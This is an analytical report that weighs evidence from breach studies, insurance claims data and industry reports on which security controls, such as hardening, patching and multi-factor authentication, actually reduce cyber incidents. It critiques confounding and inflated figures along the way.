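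One of the trees is for an attack with the Black Basta ransomware. The attackers got in through either a flaw in PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, or malware from a phishing email. The incident report doesn't show which, so the tree joins the two routes with an OR gate. Patching covers the first route, and malware protection and staff education cover the second. Once inside, the attackers created accounts, disabled the built-in antivirus program and moved between machines by remote desktop. Stricter access control and a properly configured firewall could have stopped them at that stage. Finally, they encrypted the company's virtual machines and shut down its servers.

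Across the 45 breaches, each control could have cut at least one branch in this many cases:

| Control | Breaches (of 45) | Part of Cyber Essentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 39 | Yes |
| Secure configuration | 39 | Yes |
| Logging and monitoring | 26 | No |
| Malware protection | 25 | Yes |
| Staff education | 23 | No |
| User access control | 22 | Yes |
| Security policy | 20 | No |
| Security updates | 19 | Yes |
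| Encryption | 9 | No |
| Backups | 9 | No |

The figure for updates falls from 87.5 per cent in the earlier study to 42 per cent here. I suspect this is mainly because the sample here consists of attacks instead of software flaws. Secure configuration ties for first place, in line with CIS's finding about safeguard 4.1, although both counts favour broad controls.

Cutting a branch doesn't always stop the breach, so Badva and colleagues asked how often the five controls would have been enough on their own. They found that the controls were enough in 25 of 45 cases (56 per cent) when they considered only the first step of each attack, and in 17 (38 per cent) when they considered the whole opening phase. The other 28 needed something extra, such as monitoring or staff education. They mention only the 25 in their conclusion. Both percentages are far below the 98.5 per cent figure for the same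 five controls.

Their introduction also mistakenly describes the earlier result as 131 out of 200 "breaches" completely mitigated. The 200 were vulnerabilities, and 63 of them couldn't have affected the four firms.

The 2024 study is the more informative of the two about prevention because it covers real attacks, in which common methods turn up more often than rare ones. Like the Australian figure, it still relies on judging afterwards what would have worked, and all 45 cases come from one company's customers. The 39 for firewalls needs particular care because almost every company already has a firewall, so in many of those cases the victim presumably had one that was set up badly.

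## Which controls go with fewer insurance claims?

Insurance data can supply a count of organisations that had the controls and suffered no intrusion, which the Australian figure and the CIS percentages lack. A broker knows how each customer describes its security and which customers claim. The broker Marsh McLennan matched these two sets of records in 2023. Its paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* gives a relative risk and an adoption rate for each of ten measures, which is enough to calculate their preventable shares.

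### How the study worked

Marsh's customers fill in a questionnaire called the Cyber Self-Assessment, which has hundreds of questions. The analysts turned the answers into yes or no, setting a minimum where a question asked for a percentage or a number of days. On one question about managing devices, for example, a firm had to answer "75% to 100%" to count as a yes.

They combined the answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted an event when the insurer paid a claim or when the organisation only filed a notice of circumstances, which tells the insurer about something that caused no insured loss. In that year 9.6 per cent of organisations had an event.

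For each question, Marsh calculated the relative risk, which it called "signal strength". The study covered only controls that Marsh expected to have a large effect on how often events happen, so it left out backups, incident response planning and supplier checks.

The table shows the ten strongest results. The last column applies the formula from the start of the report to the two columns before it, and was not calculated by Marsh.

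| What the organisation said | Relative risk | Share that had it | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools enforce standard settings on its systems (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Uses endpoint privilege management | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Uses advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Has a security operations centre with basic alerting | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
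| Sends staff test phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Uses network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% | 7% |
| Aims to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |
| Opens email attachments in an isolated test environment first | 1.56 | 75% | 12% |
| Has a security operations centre with round-the-clock staff and other extras | 1.56 | 85% | 8% |

Endpoint privilege management is software that controls who has administrator rights on desktops and laptops. Advanced endpoint security monitors computers for signs of an attack, and Marsh notes that newer detection and response products have replaced it. A security operations centre is an in-house or hired team that monitors alerts.

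### Why the order changes

Marsh's main finding was that hardening beats every other control "by a wide margin". This surprised the company, because insurers had mostly been asking about endpoint detection, multi-factor authentication and how administrator accounts are managed.

Hardening has the highest relative risk, but only 4 per cent of organisations lacked it, so universal adoption could remove at most 15 per cent of the events (0.04 × 4.58 / 1.183), the fifth-largest preventable share. Fast patching of high-severity flaws has a much lower relative risk, but 76 per cent of organisations lacked it, so its preventable share is 47 per cent (0.76 × 1.19 / 1.904). Endpoint privilege management has the highest share, at 56 per cent.

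Which order is useful depends on who is using it. A firm that hasn't hardened its systems should probably do that before buying anything else. The other 96 per cent already have, so the finding doesn't help them choose what to do next. An insurer or government that wants fewer events overall would use the last column, if it could trust the numbers.

The estimated shares of events that each of the ten controls would prevent aren't reliable as they stand. They add up to 205 per cent, and the top two alone exceed 100, partly because the controls overlap. Marsh warns that it considered each control in isolation, that organisations tend to have several of them together, and that nobody should add or multiply the signal strengths. If the ten controls were independent and all the differences causal, having all of them everywhere would prevent 92 per cent of events, but that figure means very little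 because the controls overlap and the differences may not all be causal.

Marsh doesn't report how many organisations it studied or give margins of error. If there were 1,000, then 40 lacked hardening, and about 18 of those had an event. Allowing only for random variation, the relative risk could be between about 3.7 and 8.4. Hardening would probably still rank first, but the ranges for the second- and tenth-ranked controls would overlap, so most of the order below hardening could be due to chance.

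### What a "yes" on the questionnaire measures

The bigger problem is confounding. The implied event rates are about 8 per cent for organisations with hardening and 45 per cent for those without, and hardening alone is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Organisations were asked whether configuration tools, such as the group policy feature in Windows networks, enforce settings and reapply them. Nearly all said yes. Those that said no may have had no central management of their computers at all, in which case they would have lacked many other controls too.

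The two patching questions suggest the same thing. Flaws get a severity score out of ten, with 9.0 and above counting as critical and 7.0 to 8.9 as high. Patching critical flaws quickly should matter more, but it has the lower relative risk, 1.57 against 2.19. An organisation that aims to patch high-severity flaws within a week presumably has the same target for critical ones. If so, Marsh's numbers split the organisations into three groups:

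| Seven-day target | Share of organisations | Event rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 11.9% |
| Critical flaws only | 29% | 9.7% |
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 24% | 5.0% |

Having a target for how quickly to patch the worst flaws is associated with about a fifth fewer claims than having no target. Extending the target to less serious flaws is associated with a fall of nearly half. One explanation is that severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers use, and Marsh's later work gives this some support. Another is that an organisation that sets the wider target is also careful about everything else. Marsh asked about targets, and an organisation can have a target but still take months to patch.

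Marsh's own tables show that sector is a confounder. In education, 18.8 per cent of organisations had an event, almost twice the overall rate. Marsh McLennan attributes this to education's slower adoption of controls, which we can check using the relative risks. Only 16 per cent of education organisations used endpoint privilege management, against 35 per cent overall, which would make events about 1.16 times as common. Multiplying the equivalent figures for all ten controls gives 1.85, which exaggerates their combined effect if they overlap. The actual ratio is 1.96, so something else about schools and universities must also raise their rate, perhaps their open networks or large numbers of users.

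Any control that schools tend to lack will therefore look more effective than it is. If a fifth of the sample was in education and endpoint privilege management did nothing, organisations without it would still have a relative risk of 1.23, because more of them would be schools. That doesn't explain most of the measured 2.92, but Marsh also didn't adjust for size or for how well an organisation runs its IT. If the true relative risk were 1.3, the preventable share would fall from 56 per cent to 16.

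### The trouble with multi-factor authentication

Marsh asked three questions about multi-factor authentication, and the answers are puzzling:

| Where the organisation required it | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| All remote logins to the network | 1.25 |
| All administrator access | 0.85 |
| Access to the most critical or sensitive data | 0.84 |
| All three together | 1.44 |

Marsh concludes that the control works only when an organisation applies it broadly, and treats a value below one as no discernible effect. Read literally, though, 0.85 means that organisations requiring the control for administrators had events 18 per cent more often than those that didn't. That difference is nearly as large as the one reported as a benefit at 1.25, but in the opposite direction.

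Broad use may well matter, since an intruder needs only one login without the extra check. That would explain why partial use does little, but not why it would go with more events, as the figures seem to imply. Marsh doesn't make clear whether the 1.44 compares organisations that had all three with everyone else, or only with those that had none. If it means everyone else, then organisations that protected administrator accounts, but not everything, must have had more events than those that left administrator accounts unprotected. Otherwise the full adopters, who did well, would have pulled the figure for administrator protection above one.

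A login check for administrators has no plausible way of causing breaches. More likely, a recent attack or a worried insurer gives an organisation a strong reason to add multi-factor authentication, and it may begin with the administrators. Insurers were tightening their requirements during this period. Marsh describes the claims as historical and doesn't give the dates of the questionnaires, so some organisations may have answered after their incident.

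Better detection can have a similar effect. An organisation that watches its systems closely will detect more intrusions and file more notices, so its controls look less effective.

All this suggests that a relative risk in this kind of data has to be well above 1.25 before it means much. The data are weak evidence both for and against multi-factor authentication, and the studies of individual accounts discussed later in this report are a better test. The 1.76 for test phishing emails also needs checking against a trial that assigns the training at random.

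The study found an association between controls and reduced risk, although Marsh McLennan (2023) announced it as a "direct link". An association is still stronger evidence than the Australian or CIS figures provide. The company also published the awkward results for multi-factor authentication, a control it had been recommending.

### What changed in 2025

Marsh repeated the exercise two years later, with answers from thousands of organisations, and the order was different. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the five most effective controls were now:

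1. hardening
2. endpoint detection and response
3. logging and monitoring
4. awareness training and phishing tests
5. incident response planning

News reports disagree about where response planning ranks. Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* puts it fourth, and Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts it at the top of the list. The fourth-place ranking comes from the version of the announcement that Marsh McLennan sent out through Business Wire, which leaves out hardening. The version now on the company's website adds hardening and moves response planning down to fifth. Fifth is almost certainly right, and neither version supports first place.

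Response planning couldn't have appeared in the 2023 ranking because Marsh excluded it. It is more worrying for anyone using these lists that the new top five includes neither management of administrator rights nor patching, the two areas with the largest preventable shares in the 2023 data.

Some of the change between the two years may come from different survey questions. The share of organisations using endpoint privilege management fell from 35 to 27 per cent, while the share with target times for patching rose from 24 to 89 per cent for high-severity flaws and from 53 to 89 per cent for critical ones. Because both patching figures are now 89 per cent, the question probably now covers any target time instead of only a seven-day one. Computer Weekly cautions that a direct comparison between the two years isn't really possible.

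If the patching question did stay the same, the 2023 relative risk of 2.19 implies that raising adoption from 24 to 89 per cent should have cut events by 41 per cent. Marsh could check its claims for a drop of roughly that size.

The 2025 figures are also much smaller. Organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a material cyber event, a relative risk of 1.15, whereas every relative risk in the 2023 table is at least 1.56. If 1.15 is typical of the control in fifth place, getting every organisation to rehearse would prevent at most 13 per cent of events, even if none do so today.

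A response plan acts mainly after someone has broken in, so its link with fewer claims needs explaining. Marsh suggests that rehearsals expose gaps, which the organisation then fixes. Computer Weekly describes this as possible but unproven. A fast response might also stop a small intrusion from growing into something worth claiming for. The link could also be due to confounding, since organisations that hold rehearsals tend to do other things properly too. In that case, the 13 per cent may be a rough measure of how much good management alone contributes to all these numbers.

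The other 2025 findings compare better and worse versions of the same control. Each additional 25 per cent of laptops and workstations with endpoint detection went with a further 10 per cent drop in the likelihood of a breach. If these drops compound, a breach is 34 per cent less likely with full coverage than with none. Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication went with a 9 per cent lower likelihood of a breach than other types. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that results were better where the endpoint software blocked threats instead of only reporting them. It also reports that patching by severity score alone was a weaker signal than regular assessments, penetration tests and automated patching.

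Marsh concludes that how well a control is implemented now matters more than whether a company has it. That makes sense, because nearly all of its customers now say they have the basic controls. Adoption of multi-factor authentication has reached 90 to 100 per cent, so answers about it do little to distinguish safer companies from riskier ones. But the evidence is uneven. In the 2023 table, better-equipped security operations centres had a weaker signal than basic ones (1.56 against 2.19), whereas in the 2025 report, extra capabilities strengthen the signal.

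### Cyber Essentials and the claims figures

Four of the five controls in Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme have a close counterpart in Marsh's table: secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. Firms certify for all five controls together, so insurance data on the scheme could show the combined effect of a few controls, which the Marsh rankings can't.

The UK began choosing its controls much as Australia did. According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Her agency then asked industry to suggest others. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2025), it received many suggestions, but each would have made certification harder and more expensive,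 so the list stayed at five.

Firms have been able to certify at two levels since the scheme launched in 2014. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself and a certification body checks the answers. The "Plus" version adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

Officials have published three figures for how much less often certified organisations claim on cyber insurance:

| Published | Claim | Relative risk it implies |
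|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Certified small and medium firms 60% less likely to claim | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 80% fewer claims with the scheme in place | 5 |
| October 2024 | Certified organisations 92% less likely to claim | 12.5 |

The 60 per cent comes from NCSC (2022) and the 80 per cent from its annual review a year later. People now quote the third figure, 92 per cent. The cyber security minister, Clark, announced it at the scheme's tenth anniversary and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme works (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page puts the figure directly after a statement that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats".

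The relative risk went from 2.5 to 12.5 in about two years. A change in the controls can't be the reason, because the basic set has stayed the same since 2014. As with the Australian jump from 70 to 85 per cent, either the data or the method changed, and the announcements don't mention which.

The difference between the 80 and 92 per cent reductions may partly reflect small numbers of claims, though none of the announcements gives those numbers. If certified firms would have made 25 claims at the other group's rate, an 80 per cent reduction would leave five claims and a 92 per cent reduction would leave two, a difference of three claims.

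### What "the same policy" holds constant

Only the 80 per cent figure comes with a description of the comparison. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for the British department for science and technology, says the figure compares certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, using claims from 2022.

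Two firms with the same policy have the same exclusions and the same definition of a claim, so differences in cover can't produce the gap in claims. Comparing certified firms with all firms in the country would have been misleading, because most firms probably have no cyber insurance to claim on.

But the two groups get the policy in different ways. Anne W attributes the 92 per cent figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. According to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, this cover goes to British organisations that are certified as a whole and have a turnover below £20 million. Uncertified firms don't get it free, so they presumably paid for theirs.

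People who choose to buy insurance often have a reason to expect trouble, and they know they are insured. A small charity that got certified to win a contract may have forgotten that a policy came with the certificate by the time someone hijacks its email account. Either effect would make certified firms claim less without making them any safer.

The policy comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between the firms, which the evaluation shows are large. Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had held one, and 516 that never had. On average, the first group rated their concern about falling victim to a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the second at 3.7. Roughly 47 per cent of the first group had some other outside check on their security, while 28 per cent of the second used any other security scheme or standard. About three-quarters of certificate holders had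 taken preventive steps beyond the five controls. They also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place even without certifying.

So firms with the certificate worry more about security and do more about it in general, which must explain some of the gap in claims.

Two differences could instead make the comparison understate the controls' effect. In 2023, about 31 per cent of large firms were certified, compared with 0.2 per cent of firms with fewer than ten staff. Larger firms have more for criminals to steal, although the turnover limit keeps most of them out of the free policy. Many uncertified firms also have the controls. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, a fifth of businesses reported following all five. If some of these uncertified firms were in the comparison group, the difference in claims would be smaller than the controls' true effect.

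The evaluation couldn't determine how these differences balance out. It didn't measure attacks, because they are rare in any one organisation and firms are reluctant to disclose them. The researchers didn't have the budget or time to match similar firms in the two groups. They considered surveying firms before certification and again at least a year later, which would have removed stable differences between firms, but chose the quicker comparison. Their evidence that the controls work was confidence ratings, the insurance figure, and the study of 200 vulnerabilities by Such and colleagues. They describe that study as showing that the controls "stop up to 99%" of vulnerabilities from the internet, which is a measure of coverage. The minister's "proof" appeared on the same day as this evaluation, which had no data on attacks.

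A rough check comes from Badva and colleagues, who judged that the five controls alone would have been enough in at most 56 per cent of the 45 breaches they studied. If that is roughly right, something other than the controls must account for a good deal of the 92 per cent difference in claims. But the samples differ, because the breaches came from a security company's customers, whose attackers may be more capable than those a small British charity faces.

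### Better tests of the scheme

About 35 per cent of certificate holders certified mainly because a government contract required it. Those firms didn't sign up out of concern for security, so they should resemble uncertified firms more closely than the volunteers do. If they also claimed far less often than similar firms without government contracts, the case for the scheme would be much stronger. To make this comparison, the insurer would only need to add a question to its form asking why each customer certified.

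St James's Place, a British pensions and life insurance company, came close to this when it asked its network of more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to certify at the Plus level. The company's head of cyber security, quoted by NCSC, reports about 80 per cent fewer security incidents and credits the scheme's controls and best practice. Because the request went to the whole network, the result depends less than the insurance data on which businesses were already keen on security. But this is one company's account, and it gives no dates, incident numbers or comparison with a similar network. Companies also often take such steps after a bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever they do.

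If certification caused the entire 92 per cent difference in claims, this would be the strongest evidence yet that a few controls prevent most incidents. Certifying every firm would then remove about 92 per cent of claims, because so few already have the certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, under 1 per cent, held one in early 2024.

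Uptake among large employers has since grown enough to test this. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) puts it at about 52 per cent for the year to June 2026, up from 31 per cent in 2023. If employers without the certification are 12.5 times as likely to claim, that rise alone should have cut the number of claims from large employers by about 27 per cent. If the 92 per cent figure rests on the free policy, it comes mostly from small firms and may not apply to large ones. Insurers who cover large employers could check whether their total claims have fallen by anything close to 27 per cent.

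## Do insurance claims come from a few entry routes?

Ransomware claims do come from a few entry routes. Marsh compared claims with the controls its customers had, while the cyber insurers At-Bay and Coalition publish how the intruders got in. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one customer insured for one year). Attackers got in through a remote access service in 87 per cent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, up from 80 per cent in 2024.

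These services let staff reach the company's computers from outside. The main type is the VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection into the internal network. Another is remote desktop, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere. VPNs alone accounted for 73 per cent of ransomware intrusions with a known route, up from 38 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. None of At-Bay's 2025 ransomware claims began with an email.

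At-Bay also says that one ransomware claim in three started with a SonicWall firewall or VPN device. This figure is less reliable because At-Bay's numbers conflict. The press release, published by FF News as *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (2026), puts "27%" next to "1 in 3". In the report, SonicWall also accounts for 55 per cent of ransomware incidents that came through remote access, which would be nearly half of all ransomware claims, though the 55 per cent may leave out cases where nobody identified the device.

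At-Bay doesn't publish how many of its customers use SonicWall, so these shares don't show relative risk. If half of the customers with remote access had SonicWall devices, their 55 per cent share of the incidents would be roughly what equal risk would produce. If only a fifth had them, SonicWall users would have been about five times as likely as users of other makes to suffer such an attack.

### Frequent claims and expensive claims

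Ransomware makes up only about 16 per cent of At-Bay's claims. At Coalition it is 21 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), while business email compromise and payment fraud together make up 58 per cent. Counting money instead of claims changes the order. The last column here follows from the two before it and is not a figure the insurers published:

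| Claims in 2025 | Share of claims | Average cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-Bay: began with email | 52% | $109,000 | 29% |
| At-Bay: began with remote access | 24% | $433,000 | 53% |
| At-Bay: began with a supplier or client | 14% | $145,000 | 10% |
| Coalition: business email compromise | 31% | $27,000 | 7% |
| Coalition: payment fraud | 27% | $141,000 | 33% |
| Coalition: ransomware | 21% | $262,000 | 47% |

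An insurer should start with remote access to reduce payouts, but with email and payments to reduce the number of claims. The two need different controls. For example, none of the Essential Eight requires staff to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details. Securing mailboxes would help, but Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found no confirmed email compromise in 39 per cent of payment fraud cases.

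### Why a common route doesn't point to one control

An intruder can get through a VPN by exploiting a flaw in the device or by logging in with a stolen password. Patching addresses the flaws, and multi-factor authentication addresses the stolen passwords. In Coalition's ransomware claims, software exploits were the most common entry route at 38 per cent, followed by stolen credentials at 27 per cent, so neither control alone would have blocked even half of the entries. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026), At-Bay's Adam Tyra suggests the more drastic step of replacing vulnerable VPN devices with a cloud service, though a stolen password may still work there.

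Coalition publishes something close to a relative risk. Organisations whose VPN login page was open to the public internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. For remote desktop, the range was three to eight times. Coalition doesn't publish the share of organisations that leave these pages exposed, which is needed to estimate how many incidents could be prevented. With a relative risk of 3.5, the preventable share of incidents would be 11 per cent if 5 per cent of organisations had an exposed VPN page, and 43 per cent if 30 per cent did.

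Firm size probably inflates those ratios. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), 5.72 per cent of Coalition's customers with revenue above $100 million made a claim, compared with 1.21 per cent of those with revenue below $25 million. Larger firms have more staff working remotely, so they are more likely to run a VPN.

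Suppose a tenth of customers are large and the rest small, with those claim rates. Suppose also that half of the large firms and a tenth of the small ones have an exposed VPN page, and that the page does not affect the chance of a claim. Firms with the page would still claim 1.9 times as often as the others, because a larger share of them are large. Firms with the page actually claim three to four times as often, so exposure probably does add risk, but perhaps much less than that figure suggests.

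At-Bay's account of SonicWall has a similar problem. Tyra said in the press release that the biggest factor in a firm's ransomware risk in 2025 was whether it ran a specific type of network device, not its size or industry. Yet At-Bay's customers with revenue above $100 million had ransomware claims about 4.5 times as often as those below $25 million. Both could be true if large firms were far more likely to run the device, but At-Bay doesn't report how many firms of each size ran it.

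The control that At-Bay recommends most strongly, managed detection and response, works after the intruder is inside. Outside specialists watch a firm's systems around the clock. All the victims of the ransomware group Akira who escaped encryption had this service, and none of At-Bay's own monitoring customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. But At-Bay sells the service and doesn't say how many customers buy it. If 1,000 customers bought it, ransomware hit them at Coalition's rate of 0.32 per cent a year, and Akira was behind 40 per cent of the claims, you would expect 1.3 Akira claims. Even if the monitoring did nothing, there would be a 28 per cent chance of seeing none.

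### Did attackers move to VPNs from other routes?

If attackers simply change route when one closes, shutting the most common route prevents much less than its share of claims. At-Bay's data allow a rough test, because the company publishes ransomware frequency as an index, with 2021 set to 100. Multiplying each year's index by the VPN share splits it in two, assuming that claims with an unknown route divide in the same way:

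| Year | All ransomware | Through a VPN | Through other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| 2024 | 97 | 64 | 33 |
| 2025 | 99 | 72 | 27 |

VPN claims rose by 41 points and claims through other routes fell by 25, about three-fifths as much. This suggests that criminals partly switched to VPN attacks and partly added them to what they were already doing. The last column would have stayed at 51 if they had only added VPN attacks, and the total would have stayed at 83 if they had only switched.

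Email is the clearest case. At-Bay attributes the disappearance of ransomware that starts with an email to better filtering, and describes a "decisive attacker pivot" to tactics more likely to work. Ransomware overall kept rising, although it might have risen further without the filters. The index doesn't show whether the same criminals changed their methods or some gangs shrank while others grew.

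The number of claims also depends on how many criminals are active. Claims dipped in 2022, which At-Bay attributes partly to the war in Ukraine disrupting criminal groups in Russia and Ukraine. Ransomware frequency fell by 35 per cent that year and was back near its old level by 2024.

Akira's campaign in the second half of 2025 is evidence against complete switching. The group began targeting SonicWall devices in July, and claims from its attacks rose by 364 per cent compared with the first half of the year. Claims from all other groups stayed almost level, so total ransomware claims rose by 53 per cent. At least for those six months, attacks through a weakness in a widely used device added to other attacks rather than replacing them. Securing those devices in June would probably have prevented many claims that autumn, though Akira could have looked for another device to target.

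### What the 2026 breach reports found

Newer reports disagree about the leading route, partly because they cover different periods and victims:

| Source | What it counted | Leading routes |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 22,000 breaches, year to autumn 2025 | exploited flaws 31%, phishing 16%, stolen credentials 13% |
| At-Bay | ransomware claims, 2025 | remote access 87%, email 0% |
| Sophos | survey of 2,158 ransomware victims, published 2026 | malicious email 26%, phishing 24%, stolen credentials 23%, exploited flaws 18% |
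| Cisco Talos | its own response cases, first quarter of 2026 | phishing |

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) ranks exploited flaws as the most common entry route. Their share rose from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, and they overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years.

In *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos found the reverse. Exploited flaws fell by 14 points from its previous survey, and email came first. Its security chief said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) that attackers had turned to "easier" attacks on people's identities. Sophos surveyed victims, who may remember a suspicious email more readily than a flaw in a VPN device. That could explain part of the gap with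 At-Bay, but not the change since Sophos's previous survey.

Timing may explain more. Cisco Talos, which responds to intrusions, reports in *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) that phishing was also the most common entry route in early 2026. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) covers the second quarter and draws on cases from Coveware, the software company's ransomware response business. It reports that remote access was the most successful route "until recently" and that ransomware attackers are going back to phishing and other ways of tricking people. If so, the routes in At-Bay's 2025 data were losing ground within months. The same few routes keep turning up, but their order changes too fast for a firm to defend only against the previous year's most common one.

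### How many known flaws do attackers use?

Attacks on software flaws are even more concentrated. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 per cent of the number published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws.

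The 495 include older flaws, so the 1.4 per cent isn't the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually exploit. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of flaws with 2025 identifiers by the end of 2025. That share will grow as attackers exploit more of them. Older estimates were higher. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites one of 2.6 per cent for 2019 and another of about 6 per cent. It argues that the percentage falls because researchers publish far more flaws each year while the number exploited changes little.

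Garrity's numbers fit that explanation, since the number of published flaws rose 45 per cent from the previous six months and the number exploited rose 10 per cent. The falling percentage therefore doesn't mean that firms face fewer attacks.

The answer also depends on which list of exploited flaws is used. In September 2026, the list from the American cybersecurity agency CISA had 1,513 flaws and VulnCheck's had 4,599, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

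This concentration helps defenders only if they can tell which flaws matter and then fix them. Models that predict exploitation are improving. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) scores its latest model at 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous one, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. But Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

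Like the CIS percentages, the 1.4 per cent does not account for how often attackers use each item, so it is a poor measure of how many intrusions the patches would stop.

### Is AI speeding up exploitation?

By one measure, attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, at about 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent.

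AI can't be the main reason for the rise in exploited flaws that Verizon reported. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data come from before the surge in AI-assisted research into flaws. Verizon blames slow patching and the growing number of flaws. It still found that attackers use AI widely, and that the typical group used it for 15 techniques. Nearly all the AI-assisted malware Verizon examined used well-known methods, which existing controls should already address.

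Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped, but the evidence is thin. Criminals who find a flaw with AI don't report it or credit the tool, and the data stop in June 2026, only months after the first models with strong hacking abilities appeared.

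### Which organisations do insurers see?

Insurance claims come from firms that applied for cover, passed the insurer's checks and then reported a loss, so uninsured firms are missing from the data. At-Bay scans its customers' systems for weaknesses, so its claims come from firms that have had more warning than most. It covers businesses with revenue of up to $5 billion, but most firms in its top revenue group have between $100 million and $500 million. Coalition's customers are in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany.

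Some claims don't involve intrusions. Roughly one in fifteen of At-Bay's claims comes from a lawsuit under a Californian privacy law, often over tracking tools on company websites. No control on any of the lists would prevent these lawsuits.

Espionage is the biggest gap in the insurance data. Verizon attributes an espionage motive to 71 per cent of breaches at utilities and 33 per cent in public administration, but to none at small and medium-sized businesses. A spy who quietly copies documents leaves the victim with no ransom to pay and no stolen money to recover, and the victim may never find out. Insurance data therefore can't be used to check the Australian figure of 85 per cent, which was about that kind of intrusion.

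## Do independent studies find the same few controls?

Most of the studies agree on two controls, installing patches quickly and reducing what an outsider can reach, but on little else. Several of them use some of the same data.

The widest comparison is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a meta-review by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour. They included only studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers, tested security measures, and tracked an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim rather than an antivirus program catching a virus. After they excluded studies from before 2017, 11 from industry and seven from academia remained, containing 128 variables.

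The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour couldn't pool the results into one average. Instead, they grouped similar variables and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top. The table shows what they report for seven of the studies. BitSight and SecurityScorecard rate companies' security by scanning their systems from the internet, and Gallagher Re is a reinsurance broker.

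| Study | Outcome | Strongest factor | Result for patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh, 2023 | Claims | Hardening | Joint fourth |
| BitSight and Marsh, 2022 | Claims | BitSight's overall score | Second |
| SecurityScorecard and Marsh, 2022 | Claims | Combined score for devices and software | Second |
| Gallagher Re, 2022 | Claims | Revenue | First among technical factors |
| Coalition, 2023 | Claims | Software its maker no longer supports | 33% more likely to claim with an unfixed critical flaw |
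| IBM, 2023 | Cost of a breach | System complexity | None given |
| Web hosting companies, 2017 | Abuse of their networks | Number of addresses and domains | None given |

Woods and Seymour rank attack surface (everything an attacker could try to get in through) first and patching speed second. Their attack surface category includes hardening, but also firm size, which security controls can't reduce. They separate the reducible part from the irreducible part but combine them in the headline ranking. The evidence for the reducible part is Marsh's result for hardening and a few academic studies. One study followed Fortune 500 companies over time and found more signs of compromise on networks with more open ports (entry points that accept connections from outside).

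The evidence for patching is more consistent, but the studies are less independent than they look. Marsh took part in three of the five claims studies, and its two joint studies probably used many of the same claims. BitSight's overall score, the only factor that ranked above patching in its study, also includes patching speed. The size of the effect depends heavily on how patching is measured. Coalition found that firms with one unfixed critical flaw were 1.33 times as likely to file a claim, while firms running software that no longer gets patches were 3.69 times as likely. Some of that larger figure must reflect general neglect of IT.

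### Running a control well

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Their top two factors describe ongoing work by administrators rather than products a firm either has or lacks. The conclusion is plausible, but it's mostly an inference across studies, because hardly any of them measured both whether a firm had a control and how well the firm ran it.

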